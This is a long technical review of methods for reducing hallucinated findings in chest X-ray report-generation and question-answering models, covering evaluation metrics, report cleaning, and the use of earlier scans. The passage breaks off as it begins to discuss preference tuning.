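# Reducing hallucination in medical imaging models: retraining, preference tuning, retrieval and training-free methods compared

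## What is a hallucination in a medical imaging model, and how is it counted?

A medical vision-language model generates text from a medical image and a text prompt. Developers build these models mainly for two tasks. In report generation, the model writes the findings section of a radiology report, which describes what the image shows. In visual question answering, the model answers a question about an image, such as whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Most of the research uses chest X-rays, partly because large public collections pair them with radiologists' reports.

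Medical imaging models sometimes describe things that the image does not show, which researchers call hallucinations. A draft report may mention an enlarged heart in a patient whose heart is normal, or a change since an earlier scan that the model never received. An invented finding reads like a true one and can lead to needless tests or treatment.

### How the model turns an image into words

Most medical vision-language models combine three components. An image encoder converts the X-ray into a series of numerical vectors. A projection layer converts those vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of words. The language model receives the visual tokens and the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) as one sequence. MAIRA-2, an open model for chest X-ray reports, uses an encoder called Rad-DINO and a general language model called Vicuna-7B,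 connected by a small four-layer network.

The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CCD*, write this as

zₜ = f(v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where zₜ is the list of logits at step t, v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ for the tokens already written. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from these scores, and greedy decoding always takes the highest. The new token joins the sequence, and the model computes a fresh set of logits.

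The image is only one of the three inputs in that formula. The language model has learned from text which words tend to follow others, and radiology reports are repetitive, so after "no pleural effusion or", the word "pneumothorax" is likely whatever the X-ray shows. An early mistake stays in the sequence and affects every later word.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the prompt can make a report depart from the image. They gave LLaVA-Med v1.5, a medical model, the same X-rays with and without sections of the patients' real reports in the prompt. The "comparison" section did the most harm, because it refers to earlier scans that the model could not see. Agreement with the radiologists' reports on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) fell from 54.2 to 41.8 on a 100-point scale. But adding the "indication" section, which gives the reason for the scan, raised agreement on an enlarged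 heart from 7.5 to 14.4.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open systems. For questions about whether a finding was present, they also swapped in another patient's X-ray while keeping the text the same. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" every time, whatever the image. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no image, got 55.3% of the questions right, more than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), which both received the image. Three other multimodal models relied only partly on the X-ray. When the new X-ray had the opposite label for the finding, they changed just 48 to 54% of their previously correct answers.

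Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess correctly than free-text reports, so these percentages do not apply directly to report generation. They still matter for hallucination research because many experiments use models from the LLaVA-Med family as their baseline.

### False findings, omissions and their causes

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the image or accepted medical evidence does not support. An omission is a finding in the reference report, usually the one the radiologist wrote, that is missing from the output. *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) counts both false findings and omissions as hallucinations. It cites hallucination rates of 8 to 15% across current systems and notes that the range reflects different ways of counting, with some studies recording only whether a hallucination occurred and others grading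 its severity. Separate counts of hallucinations and omissions are more useful for comparing remedies, because a model that makes fewer statements will usually make fewer unsupported ones but omit more findings.

Researchers also differ on what to check the output against. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) asked two radiologists to compare each report with the X-ray itself. Under the study's rules, calling an abnormal structure normal is a false finding, so a reassuring sentence can also be a hallucination. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a false finding as an abnormality that appears in the output but not in the reference report. Nearly all automatic scores use the reference report, because software can compare two texts more easily than a text with an image.

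*MedHEval* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15,976 question-and-answer pairs, sorts hallucinations by cause. One cause is misreading the image. In the paper's example, a model reports an enlarged spleen on a chest X-ray, along with a heart 16 cm across that "could indicate severe cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). The spleen is not in the picture, and the heart is not enlarged.

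A model can also describe the image correctly but get medical facts wrong. In one example, the question is what might cause the lung consolidation in an image. The output correctly defines consolidation as air spaces filled with fluid, but lists asthma and pleural effusion among the causes. The benchmark marks both as errors and gives pulmonary edema and lung cancer as correct answers.

The remaining cause is ignoring the patient's context. One question describes a patient with a history of pneumonia in the left lower lobe and an X-ray showing an existing opacity at the base of the right lung, then asks whether the lungs are a plausible source of the patient's fever. The model incorrectly answers no.

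The cause of a hallucination matters because a remedy may work for only one kind of cause. Making a model attend more closely to the image cannot teach it what causes consolidation, and the training-free methods that Chang and colleagues tried did little to reduce errors of knowledge and context.

### The four routes and the claim under test

Researchers have tried four main ways to reduce hallucinations. Retraining on curated reports trains the model further on reports edited to remove statements that the image cannot support. Preference tuning trains the model on pairs of outputs, one marked as better, to make it more likely to write outputs like the better one. Retrieval-augmented generation finds similar cases or medical texts and adds them to the model's input. Training-free methods leave the model's weights unchanged and act only when the model is used, for example by adjusting the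 logits before each token is chosen.

Zhang and colleagues, who propose a training-free method called Clinical Contrastive Decoding, argue that retraining is expensive and needs extensive data preparation, some of which relies on proprietary models such as GPT-4V. They say that restructured training data, commercial clean-up tools and retrieval often raise privacy concerns. Retrieval also needs a good collection to search, which a hospital with few resources may struggle to build. They add that relying on retrieval makes a system less practical in out-of-distribution settings, where the data differ from the training data in hospital, scanner, disease mix or task.

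Zhang and colleagues argue that training-free methods avoid the cost, privacy risk and fragility of other methods, but they don't measure this. In their appendix, they rule out comparisons with methods that need additional training or an external collection of documents. They also concede that training-free methods designed for general images struggle in radiology, which they attribute partly to greyscale images and a shortage of varied medical data.

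### The datasets

A handful of public datasets supply most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Contents | Typical test portion |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays from 227,835 studies, with reports | 2,461 studies |
| IU-Xray | 7,470 chest X-rays and 3,955 reports | 3,307 frontal-view cases |
| CheXpert Plus | 223,462 image-report pairs from 64,725 patients | 72 frontal-view cases |
| Medical-CXR-VQA | Questions about MIMIC-CXR images, in six categories | 78,124 image-question pairs |
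| SLAKE and VQA-RAD | Questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans | 3,610 questions on 494 images, as rebuilt for MedHEval |

The test portions in the first four rows are the ones Zhang and colleagues used. The CheXpert Plus portion has only 72 cases, so a small difference on it may be due to chance. MIMIC-CXR supplies the images for Medical-CXR-VQA and for much of MedHEval, so good results on all three do not show that a method works on images from other sources.

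Many of the questions are based on reports rather than a new reading of the image. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions and answers from the reports, and told it in the prompt that it had no access to the image. Any mistake or gap in a report can therefore carry over into the answer treated as correct.

### How each score works

CheXbert automatically labels 14 categories in a report as present, absent or uncertain. Twelve are abnormalities, including pneumonia, edema, fracture and pleural effusion. The other two are "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding". CheXbert F1 measures how well the labels for the model's report match those for the reference report. Precision is the share of findings in the model's report that are also in the reference, and recall is the share of findings in the reference that are also in the model's report. F1 is 2 × precision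 × recall / (precision + recall).

Different papers' "CheXbert" scores are often not comparable because they are calculated differently. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* explains that some studies compute CheXbert F1 over all 14 categories and others over only the five most common findings. Some pool all the labels before calculating F1, while others average over the categories, which gives rare findings more weight. Chang and colleagues use the name CheXbert for a different measure, the cosine similarity between two lists of labels.

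CHAIR counts hallucinated findings directly. If G is the set of findings in the generated report and S the set in the reference, both extracted by CheXbert, then

CHAIR = |G − S| / |G|

CHAIR is the share of findings in the output that the reference lacks. Chang and colleagues also report recall, because a report with few findings can have a low CHAIR.

RadGraph-F1 covers more than a fixed list of labels. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how it is calculated. The RadGraph model converts each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities, such as "effusion" or "left lung", and whose edges are the relations between them. The scoring program counts nodes that match in wording and type, and edges that match in endpoints and relation type. It then averages the F1 for entities and the F1 for relations. *RadAgents*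 (2025) points out that the matching is literal, so a correct synonym can lose points.

*RaTEScore* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was designed to fix that problem. It extracts entities from both reports and labels each as anatomy, an abnormality, a disease, a ruled-out abnormality or a ruled-out disease. It represents each entity as a vector, with synonyms such as "lung" and "pulmonary" close together, and pairs each entity in one report with its nearest match in the other. If the paired entities have different types, as when one report states a pleural effusion and the other rules it out, it lowers their similarity. It then applies learned weights to each pair of types, so that agreement on an abnormality can matter more than agreement on a normal structure. Finally, it repeats the comparison in the opposite direction and takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

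Model-graded scores hand the comparison to a language model. *GREEN* (2024) uses an open model with fewer than seven billion parameters to find and classify errors. CRIMSON uses GPT-5.2 and weights each finding by its importance: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment without being urgent, 0.25 if minor, and 0 if expected or harmless. When the matched findings have no errors of detail, such as the wrong side or size, the score is

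(weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all reference findings

Another formula compresses negative scores to keep them above −1. A normal template, with no abnormalities filled in, scores 0 when the patient has any abnormality with a nonzero weight. For MedHEval's open-ended knowledge questions, Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate hallucination from 0 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.83 with those of two human annotators.

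### A worked example

Suppose the reference report contains two findings, pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). One model's output names effusion, edema, cardiomegaly and pneumonia. Three of the four are not in the reference, so CHAIR is 3/4. The output has one of the two reference findings, so recall is 1/2. Another output names only effusion, so its CHAIR is 0, but its recall is still 1/2. The table also gives F1 for this single report, and the CRIMSON score if every finding has a weight of 0.5.

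| Output | CHAIR | Recall | F1 | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, edema, cardiomegaly, pneumonia | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| Effusion only | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| No abnormality named | no value (0/0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The report that names no findings would be useless to this patient, but it contains no false findings, so CHAIR alone cannot distinguish it from a careful report. The same problem occurs with real models. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the medical models RadFM and CheXagent had almost identical CHAIR values, 6.89% and 6.88%, but CheXagent found 33.9% of the reference findings and RadFM only 24.7%.

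### What the scores miss

Reference reports are incomplete. Schwartz and colleagues point out that if the radiologist and the model both leave out a finding, comparing the two texts cannot reveal the omission. If instead the model correctly reports a finding that the radiologist did not mention, CHAIR counts it as a hallucination. Radiologists differ most over harmless findings, such as age-related changes in the spine, so CRIMSON gives those no weight. Reports also contain history that cannot be seen in the image. Chang and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove this history from 500 MIMIC-CXR reports before scoring, and kept 490 after human checks.

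CHAIR does not count inventions that fall outside the 14 categories, such as the spleen and the 16 cm measurement in MedHEval's example, or a made-up comparison with an earlier scan. The categories also do not record sides, so an effusion on the wrong side still counts as a match. CheXbert can also be unreliable on unfamiliar reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that CheXbert's performance varied on its CXR-27 dataset and built a second labeller.

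Question-answering scores can also miss hallucinations. On Medical-CXR-VQA, Zhang and colleagues check whether each correct label appears in the model's answer but do not penalise extra labels because, they say, it is hard to decide which additions in a free-text answer are hallucinations. Their score therefore cannot detect hallucinated additions, and a model that listed every possible label would get full marks. With no penalty for false positives, precision is always 1 and F1 becomes 2 × recall / (1 + recall), which adds no information beyond recall.

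Accuracy on yes-or-no questions depends heavily on how many of the correct answers are "yes". In one block of 452 questions in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, every finding was present, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. They therefore also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "yes" cases and the accuracy on "no" cases. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

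Schwartz and colleagues tested whether report scores favor empty reports by comparing MAIRA-2's reports on 150 studies with an empty report, counting ties as half a win. The empty report won 6.7% of the time under RadGraph-F1, 10.7% under GREEN, 21.0% under CheXbert F1 and 54.7% under CRIMSON. CRIMSON's figure is high partly by design, since a report scores below zero when its false findings outweigh its correct ones. The empty report's 90.7% win rate under BERTScore, a general measure of text similarity, is much harder to defend.

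### How well the scores agree with radiologists

The usual test of an automatic score is ReXVal, a set of 50 MIMIC-CXR studies with four candidate reports each. Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, including false findings, omissions, and mistakes in location or severity. Baharoon and colleagues compared scores with the counts of clinically significant errors, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Schwartz and colleagues used a narrower test, measuring how often a score rates the report with fewer errors higher when it compares two reports on the same X-ray, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

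| Score | Kendall's τ, range over four sets of candidates (Baharoon and colleagues) | Same-image agreement on false findings (Schwartz and colleagues) | Same-image agreement on omissions (Schwartz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert (F1 in the same-image tests) | 0.18–0.46 | 56.2%* | 63.6% |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.41–0.64 | 67.2% | 49.7%* |
| RaTEScore | 0.39–0.57 | not tested | not tested |
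| GREEN | 0.62–0.70 | 71.4% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.54–0.67 | 46.1%* | 51.9%* |

\* Not significantly better than chance.

ROUGE-L, which compares sequences of words, seems to do fairly well in the first column but does no better than chance in the other two. Report length probably explains much of the difference. Baharoon and colleagues' correlations compare reports on different patients, and Schwartz and colleagues found that the number of errors in ReXVal has a correlation of 0.55 with report length alone. The other two columns are a better guide because they compare reports on the same X-ray, which holds the difficulty of the case fixed. CRIMSON's lead there is also more convincing than its developers' own results, because it was measured by a team with a rival score.

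*Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* calls RadGraph-F1 the individual metric that best matches radiologists' judgements, while *GREEN* calls its correlation with them low. Both can be true because the other metrics at the time were weak. *Faithful AI in Medicine* reports that, in the same period, BLEU, another word-overlap score, and an F1 based on 14 chest findings did not align with radiologists' ratings.

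Another weakness of ReXVal for studying hallucination is that its candidates are real reports written about other patients, not model output. Schwartz and colleagues therefore had two radiologists mark errors in 100 reports generated by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. In ranking these reports by false findings, CRIMSON agreed with each radiologist about 76% of the time. CheXbert F1 agreed with one radiologist 48.5% of the time and the other 60.8%, while RadGraph-F1 agreed 42.9% and 57.7% of the time. These four rates were not distinguishable from chance. Papers on reducing hallucination rely heavily on CheXbert F1 and RadGraph-F1, so a gain in either score is weak evidence that a model invents fewer findings.

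The radiologists did not agree closely with each other either. Their rankings by omissions had a τ of only 0.39, and the reliability of a single reader's total error count was 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scores therefore differ from the radiologists' judgments partly because the radiologists differ among themselves.

The top-ranked model can also depend on the score used. On RexGradient, a benchmark of about 160,000 chest X-ray studies, the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists CheXOne-Reasoning first on RadGraph-F1 and CheXOne-Instruct first on CheXbert. HR1.5+, the model the report introduces, comes first on a model-graded score that its developers designed.

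## Does retraining on cleaned-up reports help?

The case for retraining on curated reports is strongest for reducing invented comparisons with earlier scans, because ordinary radiology reports are full of comparisons that a model cannot check. There is much less evidence that this retraining also reduces false findings.

### Why ordinary reports teach hallucination

Radiologists usually have more than a single image, such as earlier scans, a side view of the chest or the patient's history, and they refer to these in their reports. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. That probably overestimates how many reports make comparisons, because the keyword "change" can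 also describe a finding, as in "bony change". Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, cite a rate of 40% for the whole dataset.

In training, the model receives the image and prompt and has to predict the radiologist's report, one token at a time. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the next token in the radiologist's report, v the visual tokens and x the prompt. The loss falls whenever the model gives yₜ a higher probability, whether or not the input contains evidence for it. If a report calls the heart "unchanged" and the earlier scan is not in the input, the model can only learn how often radiologists use that word in similar sentences. It will then use the word about as often for new patients.

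Bannur and colleagues measured this effect in their model, MAIRA-2. They trained one version without earlier scans, earlier reports or the "comparison" section, then tested it on 2,181 cases. It mentioned a comparison in 75.8% of its reports, although it had nothing to compare the image with. Another version, trained without side views or the "technique" section (which lists the views taken), mentioned a side view in 36.1% of its reports, compared with 35.6% of the radiologists' reports.

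### Removing what the image cannot support

Developers can either give the model the missing information or delete the text that depends on it. *VividMed* (2024) argues for deletion because most public datasets lack some of the material that radiologists refer to. Its developers had Llama 3 70B, an open language model, remove references to outside information and otherwise change the sentences as little as possible.

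Ramesh and colleagues had tried deletion two years earlier. They edited 103 reports by hand and used them to develop two cleaning methods. In one, a classifier flagged sentences that referred to earlier scans and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a small model called GILBERT labelled every token "keep" or "remove". GILBERT was more accurate and cheaper, so the team used it to clean the whole dataset. It shortened "There are large bilateral pleural effusions but decreased since previous" to "There are large bilateral pleural effusions." But its deletions could leave broken sentences, such as one ending "congestive heart failure vascular cephalization".

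They then retrained a system that builds reports from stored sentences. A radiologist and two medical students prepared a test set of 2,192 reports with no references to earlier scans. Training on cleaned text raised RadGraph-F1 in all four configurations, but only by 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their headline result is a rise in BERTScore from 0.2292 to 0.2351, a relative gain of 2.57% that they mistakenly call absolute. Such small gains are unsurprising because cleaning the text gives the model no new information about the image.

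Deletion does not work for every sentence. "Heart size is stable" does not tell the reader whether the heart is normal or enlarged, so Ramesh and colleagues asked their annotators to describe the heart's current state instead. A language model that sees only the text cannot do that. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to clean reports for preference tuning. GPT-4 labeled how much of each line depended on an earlier scan as "none", "partial" or "all". It rewrote the "partial" lines, and lines marked "all", such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", were dropped. Dropping a line like this removes an unsupported comparison, but it also removes an example of a radiologist commenting on the heart, which could make omissions more likely.

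Cleaning reports under a broad definition of unsupported text can remove real diagnoses. To prepare reports for a different task, Bannur and colleagues had GPT-4 split them into sentences with one finding each and leave out clinical interpretation. When they checked the process on MIMIC-CXR, it had kept 96.2% of cardiomegaly labels but only 3.4% of pneumonia labels. Radiologists often mention pneumonia as a possible explanation for an opacity, and the prompt included an instruction to remove such speculation.

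### How LLaVA-Rad was built

LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray model with seven billion parameters, shows how report cleaning fits into a full training process. The preprint *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model* (Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025.

The researchers first selected frontal X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR training set. The standard software, which finds report sections by their headings, extracted a findings section for 162,969 images. Many other reports used different headings or put the findings under "impression", the section for the radiologist's conclusions.

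GPT-4 then cleaned the reports. The prompt told it to remove patient history and comparisons, and to rewrite any change as a description of the current image. It included this example, about air around the right lung:

| Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|
| "The small right apical pneumothorax has decreased slightly in size", followed by its old and new measurements | "The small right apical pneumothorax measures 10mm." |

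Even this model answer includes claims that the image cannot support. One sentence still calls a bruise on the lung "grossly stable", which implies an earlier scan. The 10 mm measurement is also a problem because an X-ray image given to a model usually has no scale. Bannur and colleagues make this point about a case in which both MAIRA-2 and Google's Med-Gemini placed the tip of a breathing tube 4.5 cm above the point where the windpipe divides, while the radiologist put it at 3.7 cm.

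GPT-4 also sorted each report into sections. In one report, where all the text was under "impression", it moved the description of a feeding tube, the heart and the lungs into "findings" and left the advice about repositioning the tube under "impression". The sorted reports yielded 237,073 usable image-text pairs. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues combined these with the 162,969 original pairs, so LLaVA-Rad also learned from uncleaned text.

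The developers trained the model in three stages. First, they trained the image encoder on 697,435 image-text pairs from seven datasets. Five of the datasets had labels but no reports, so the developers generated text from the labels. Next, they trained only the projection layer, with only the image as input. Finally, they added the reason for the scan to the prompt and trained the projection layer and language model together, using LoRA.

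LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, keeps the language model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) Training changes only A and B. For example, if W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. Full fine-tuning would update all 16.8 million.

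### How much did cleaning contribute?

LLaVA-Rad did well against the models of its time. On 2,461 MIMIC-CXR test cases, its CheXbert F1, pooled over 14 categories, was 57.3 out of 100. Med-PaLM M, a Google model with 84 billion parameters, scored 53.6, and LLaVA-Med scored 27.2. However, a GPT-4-based grader found only 6.79% of LLaVA-Rad's reports free of clinically significant errors.

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also claim a 10.1% relative lead over Med-PaLM M on RadGraph, with 29.4 against 26.7. Bannur and colleagues list those two scores under different versions of the metric. MAIRA-1, an earlier Microsoft model, scores 24.3 on one version and 29.6 on the other, so the lead may be due to the difference in scoring.

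Ablations, in which developers remove or replace one part of a system and retrain it, are more informative about whether cleaning helped than comparisons with other models. Those models also differ in their encoders and data, so the comparisons cannot isolate the effect of cleaning.

| Version of LLaVA-Rad | CheXbert F1, pooled | CheXbert F1, averaged over categories | RadGraph | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
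| Full system: original and GPT-4 text | 57.3 | 39.5 | 29.4 | 30.6 |
| Original text only | 55.7 | 39.1 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4 text only | 56.2 | 38.6 | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Encoder pre-trained on MIMIC-CXR only | 55.5 | 38.4 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| No chest X-ray pre-training of the encoder | 55.6 | 38.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 |
| Ready-made BiomedCLIP encoder | 49.6 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 29.3 |
| No final fine-tuning stage | 50.6 | 30.7 | 25.0 | 16.4 |

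Adding the GPT-4 text to the original text raised pooled F1 by 1.6 points but did not improve the RadGraph score. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues say that GPT-4 text alone gives more factually accurate reports than original text alone, but their results are mixed. GPT-4 text alone scored 0.5 points higher on pooled F1, 0.5 points lower on averaged F1 and 2.1 points lower on RadGraph. The half-point differences are too small to interpret, since the 95% confidence interval for MAIRA-2's pooled F1, measured on a test set of the same size, extends about one point either side.

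The small gain may come from extra data rather than cleaning, because the GPT-4 set has 45% more image-text pairs than the original set. The test could also understate the benefit of cleaning, because the reference reports still contain comparisons and a model can lose points for leaving them out. This probably has little effect on CheXbert F1, since cleaned versions of the test reports scored 96.7 against the originals. A bigger limitation is that the ablation does not count invented comparisons, the error that cleaning was mainly meant to prevent.

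The choice of encoder made a larger difference. Switching to BiomedCLIP, a ready-made medical encoder, lowered pooled F1 by 7.7 points. Skipping the chest X-ray pre-training lowered it by only 1.7 points, so that pre-training probably explains only a small part of the gap. Image resolution may explain some of the rest, since LLaVA-Rad's encoder takes images 518 pixels across, compared with the 224 or 336 typical of LLaVA-Med.

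### Giving the model the missing context

MAIRA-2 and Libra keep the comparisons in the reports and also give the model the earlier scan. If this works, the model learns to write "unchanged" when the two scans look alike. It could also describe real changes, which a model trained only on cleaned text never learns to do.

Bannur and colleagues trained MAIRA-2 on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients, drawn from MIMIC-CXR, the Spanish dataset PadChest and a private collection from US hospitals. The input can include the current frontal and side views, the earlier frontal view and its report, and the current report's indication, technique and comparison sections. The researchers updated all the language model's weights but kept the image encoder fixed.

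This training made the model invent comparisons less often, but did not eliminate them. When Bannur and colleagues withheld the earlier study and comparison section, the trained model mentioned a comparison in 38.6% of reports, compared with 75.8% for the version trained without those inputs. The training reduced mentions of a missing side view much more, from 36.1% to 5.1%, in a test that withheld that view and the technique section. In one example, the comparison section listed no earlier scan, but MAIRA-2 still described the aorta as "unchanged".

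When the earlier study and comparison section are withheld, a model trained to use them also does worse than one that never used them. Bannur and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge what share of the generated sentences the reference report supported. The share was 45.5% for the model trained to use this context and 50.6% for the other. A hospital that cannot reliably supply earlier scans may therefore get fewer invented comparisons but more unsupported statements overall.

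MAIRA-2 also seems to use the comparison section as a cue for when to mention change. Withholding that section alone cut word overlap (ROUGE-L) from 38.4 to 29.8. Withholding the earlier image and report cut it only to 37.9, although agreement on findings also fell. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be taking shortcuts from the text instead of making full use of the images. The comparison section is also part of the report the model is supposed to draft, so it may not exist yet when a hospital runs the model.

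MAIRA-2 can also draw a box around each finding by writing coordinates on a 100 by 100 grid as special tokens. On a test set from the private collection, the reference reports supported 74.1% of its sentences. Of the supported sentences with boxes, 68.8% had them in the right place. Training on boxes did not clearly improve ordinary reports. Averaged CheXbert F1 was 42.7 with box training and 41.8 without it, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The boxes mainly help a radiologist check a finding quickly.

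One radiologist reviewed 20 of these reports and accepted 123 of 135 sentences as written. Of the 25 corrections, 15 were for omissions. On MIMIC-CXR, the reference reports supported only 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences. Both the dataset and the method of checking differ, so the review does not show that the MIMIC-CXR figure is too low.

*Libra* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) changes the connector between the image encoder and the language model. The new connector combines features from all 12 layers of the encoder and compares the current image with one earlier image. If there is no earlier image, it uses a copy of the current one, so that the comparison shows no change. The same team later proposed Clinical Contrastive Decoding as an alternative to retraining.

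The connector needs to distinguish this copy from a real earlier scan. It therefore adds a learned signal, b, to the earlier image's features, scaled by how similar the two images are:

b′ = b × ((s + 1)/2)⁸

Here s is the cosine similarity of the two images' features, and the exponent is the fourth root of the language model's hidden size, 4,096. An exact copy has s = 1 and receives the full signal. At s = 0.8, the signal falls to 43%.

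Zhang and colleagues trained the connector on about 1.2 million image-text pairs, all from MIMIC-CXR and datasets derived from it. Many pairs reuse the same images with different text, such as a findings section or a question and answer. They then used LoRA to fine-tune the language model on findings sections.

The table compares the three systems on MIMIC-CXR, with the single-image model MAIRA-1 as a baseline. "RadGraph, partial" is the more lenient version of the RadGraph score.

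| | MAIRA-1 | LLaVA-Rad | MAIRA-2 | Libra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to missing context | – | GPT-4 rewrites reports | Earlier study, side view and report sections as input | Earlier image, or a copy of the current one |
| Language-model training | – | LoRA | All weights | LoRA |
| CheXbert F1, pooled | 55.7 | 57.3 | 58.1 | 55.3 |
| CheXbert F1, averaged | 38.6 | 39.5 | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 24.3 | – | 34.6 | 32.4 |
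| RadGraph, partial | 29.6 | 29.4 | 39.6 | 36.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 28.9 | 30.6 | 38.4 | 36.2 |

MAIRA-2 and Libra outperform LLaVA-Rad by a wide margin on RadGraph and ROUGE-L but by little or nothing on CheXbert F1. Their prompts include more sections of the radiologist's report, which probably helps them match the report's wording.

Giving Libra real earlier scans improved its scores only slightly. RadGraph-F1 rose from 32.4 to 32.9 and pooled CheXbert F1 from 55.3 to 55.9. The table shows the results without these scans. Ordinary fine-tuning of the language model had a much larger effect, raising RadGraph-F1 from 22.5 to 30.8 in a version trained only on findings sections. Adding the other reports and questions to the first stage of training raised it to 32.9.

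Removing the signal that marks a copied image lowered RadGraph-F1 by only 0.2 points. This is a weak test of the signal's value, because the signal is meant for patients without an earlier study, and Bannur and colleagues found that 88.6% of the MIMIC-CXR test cases have one. The remaining cases have little effect on the average.

### Does narrow training weaken general abilities?

The main objection to retraining on cleaned-up reports is that training on one kind of text can weaken a model's reasoning and its ability to follow instructions. A model trained to write findings sections may ignore a request for a different format or answer follow-up questions badly. It could also become worse at using medical knowledge and patient history, which Chang and colleagues identified as separate sources of hallucination. Zhang and colleagues add in the CCD paper that radiology models often learn only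 one task, which limits how widely training-free methods can be used with them.

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues accept a trade-off between performance in radiology and broad usefulness, but their experiments show only the gain in radiology. LLaVA-Med made fewer errors than the general LLaVA model, and LLaVA-Rad made fewer still. All the tests were on chest X-rays, so they cannot show which general abilities the model lost.

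The evidence on combining tasks is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues added questions and other report sections to the first stage of Libra's training, pooled CheXbert F1 fell from 52.5 to 43.6. Fine-tuning on findings sections then raised it to 55.9, higher than the version trained without the extra material. For MAIRA-2, leaving ordinary reports out of training lowered the averaged CheXbert F1 of reports with bounding boxes from 40.9 to 19.6. Learning several radiology tasks can therefore help, but these tasks are closely related, so the results provide little evidence about general reasoning.

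Developers of specialised models reply that a narrow model can be worth having if it is small and does its job well. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues say LLaVA-Rad runs on a single graphics processor and expect clinicians to fine-tune it on their own data. Developers can also point out that LoRA leaves the original language-model weights intact. A hospital can therefore remove the added matrices to get the general model back, but it then loses the specialised training.

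The other response to the complaint about single-task training is to train for more tasks. *RadVLM model* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025) presents a seven-billion-parameter model designed for conversation as well as several chest X-ray tasks. *Rad-Phi4-Vision-CXR* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact model that writes reports and answers detailed questions about abnormalities and the placement of tubes. Both models address the complaint, but handling more chest X-ray tasks is not the same as general reasoning.

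General models have also improved since the developers of LLaVA-Rad compared it with GPT-4V, which had a pooled CheXbert F1 of 35.5. According to *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, was the first mainstream model to score significantly better on that exam with the images than without them. Answering exam questions is different from writing reports, but LLaVA-Rad's 22-point lead over GPT-4V is no longer good evidence that a specialised model will beat the best general ones.

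## Does preference tuning help?

Preference tuning can greatly reduce one kind of hallucination, invented comparisons with an earlier scan. It also raises general accuracy scores, but these gains are weaker evidence because developers often use a similar score to choose the training examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model only reports to imitate, while preference tuning also gives it reports to avoid. Having radiologists choose the preferred and rejected reports for tens of thousands of pairs would cost too much, so researchers usually build the pairs automatically. They edit a radiologist's report, rank several of the model's own reports, or insert errors into a correct report.

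### What the loss rewards

Most of these studies use direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a variant of it. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the image and prompt, y⁺ is the preferred report and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the whole report y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before tuning. β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

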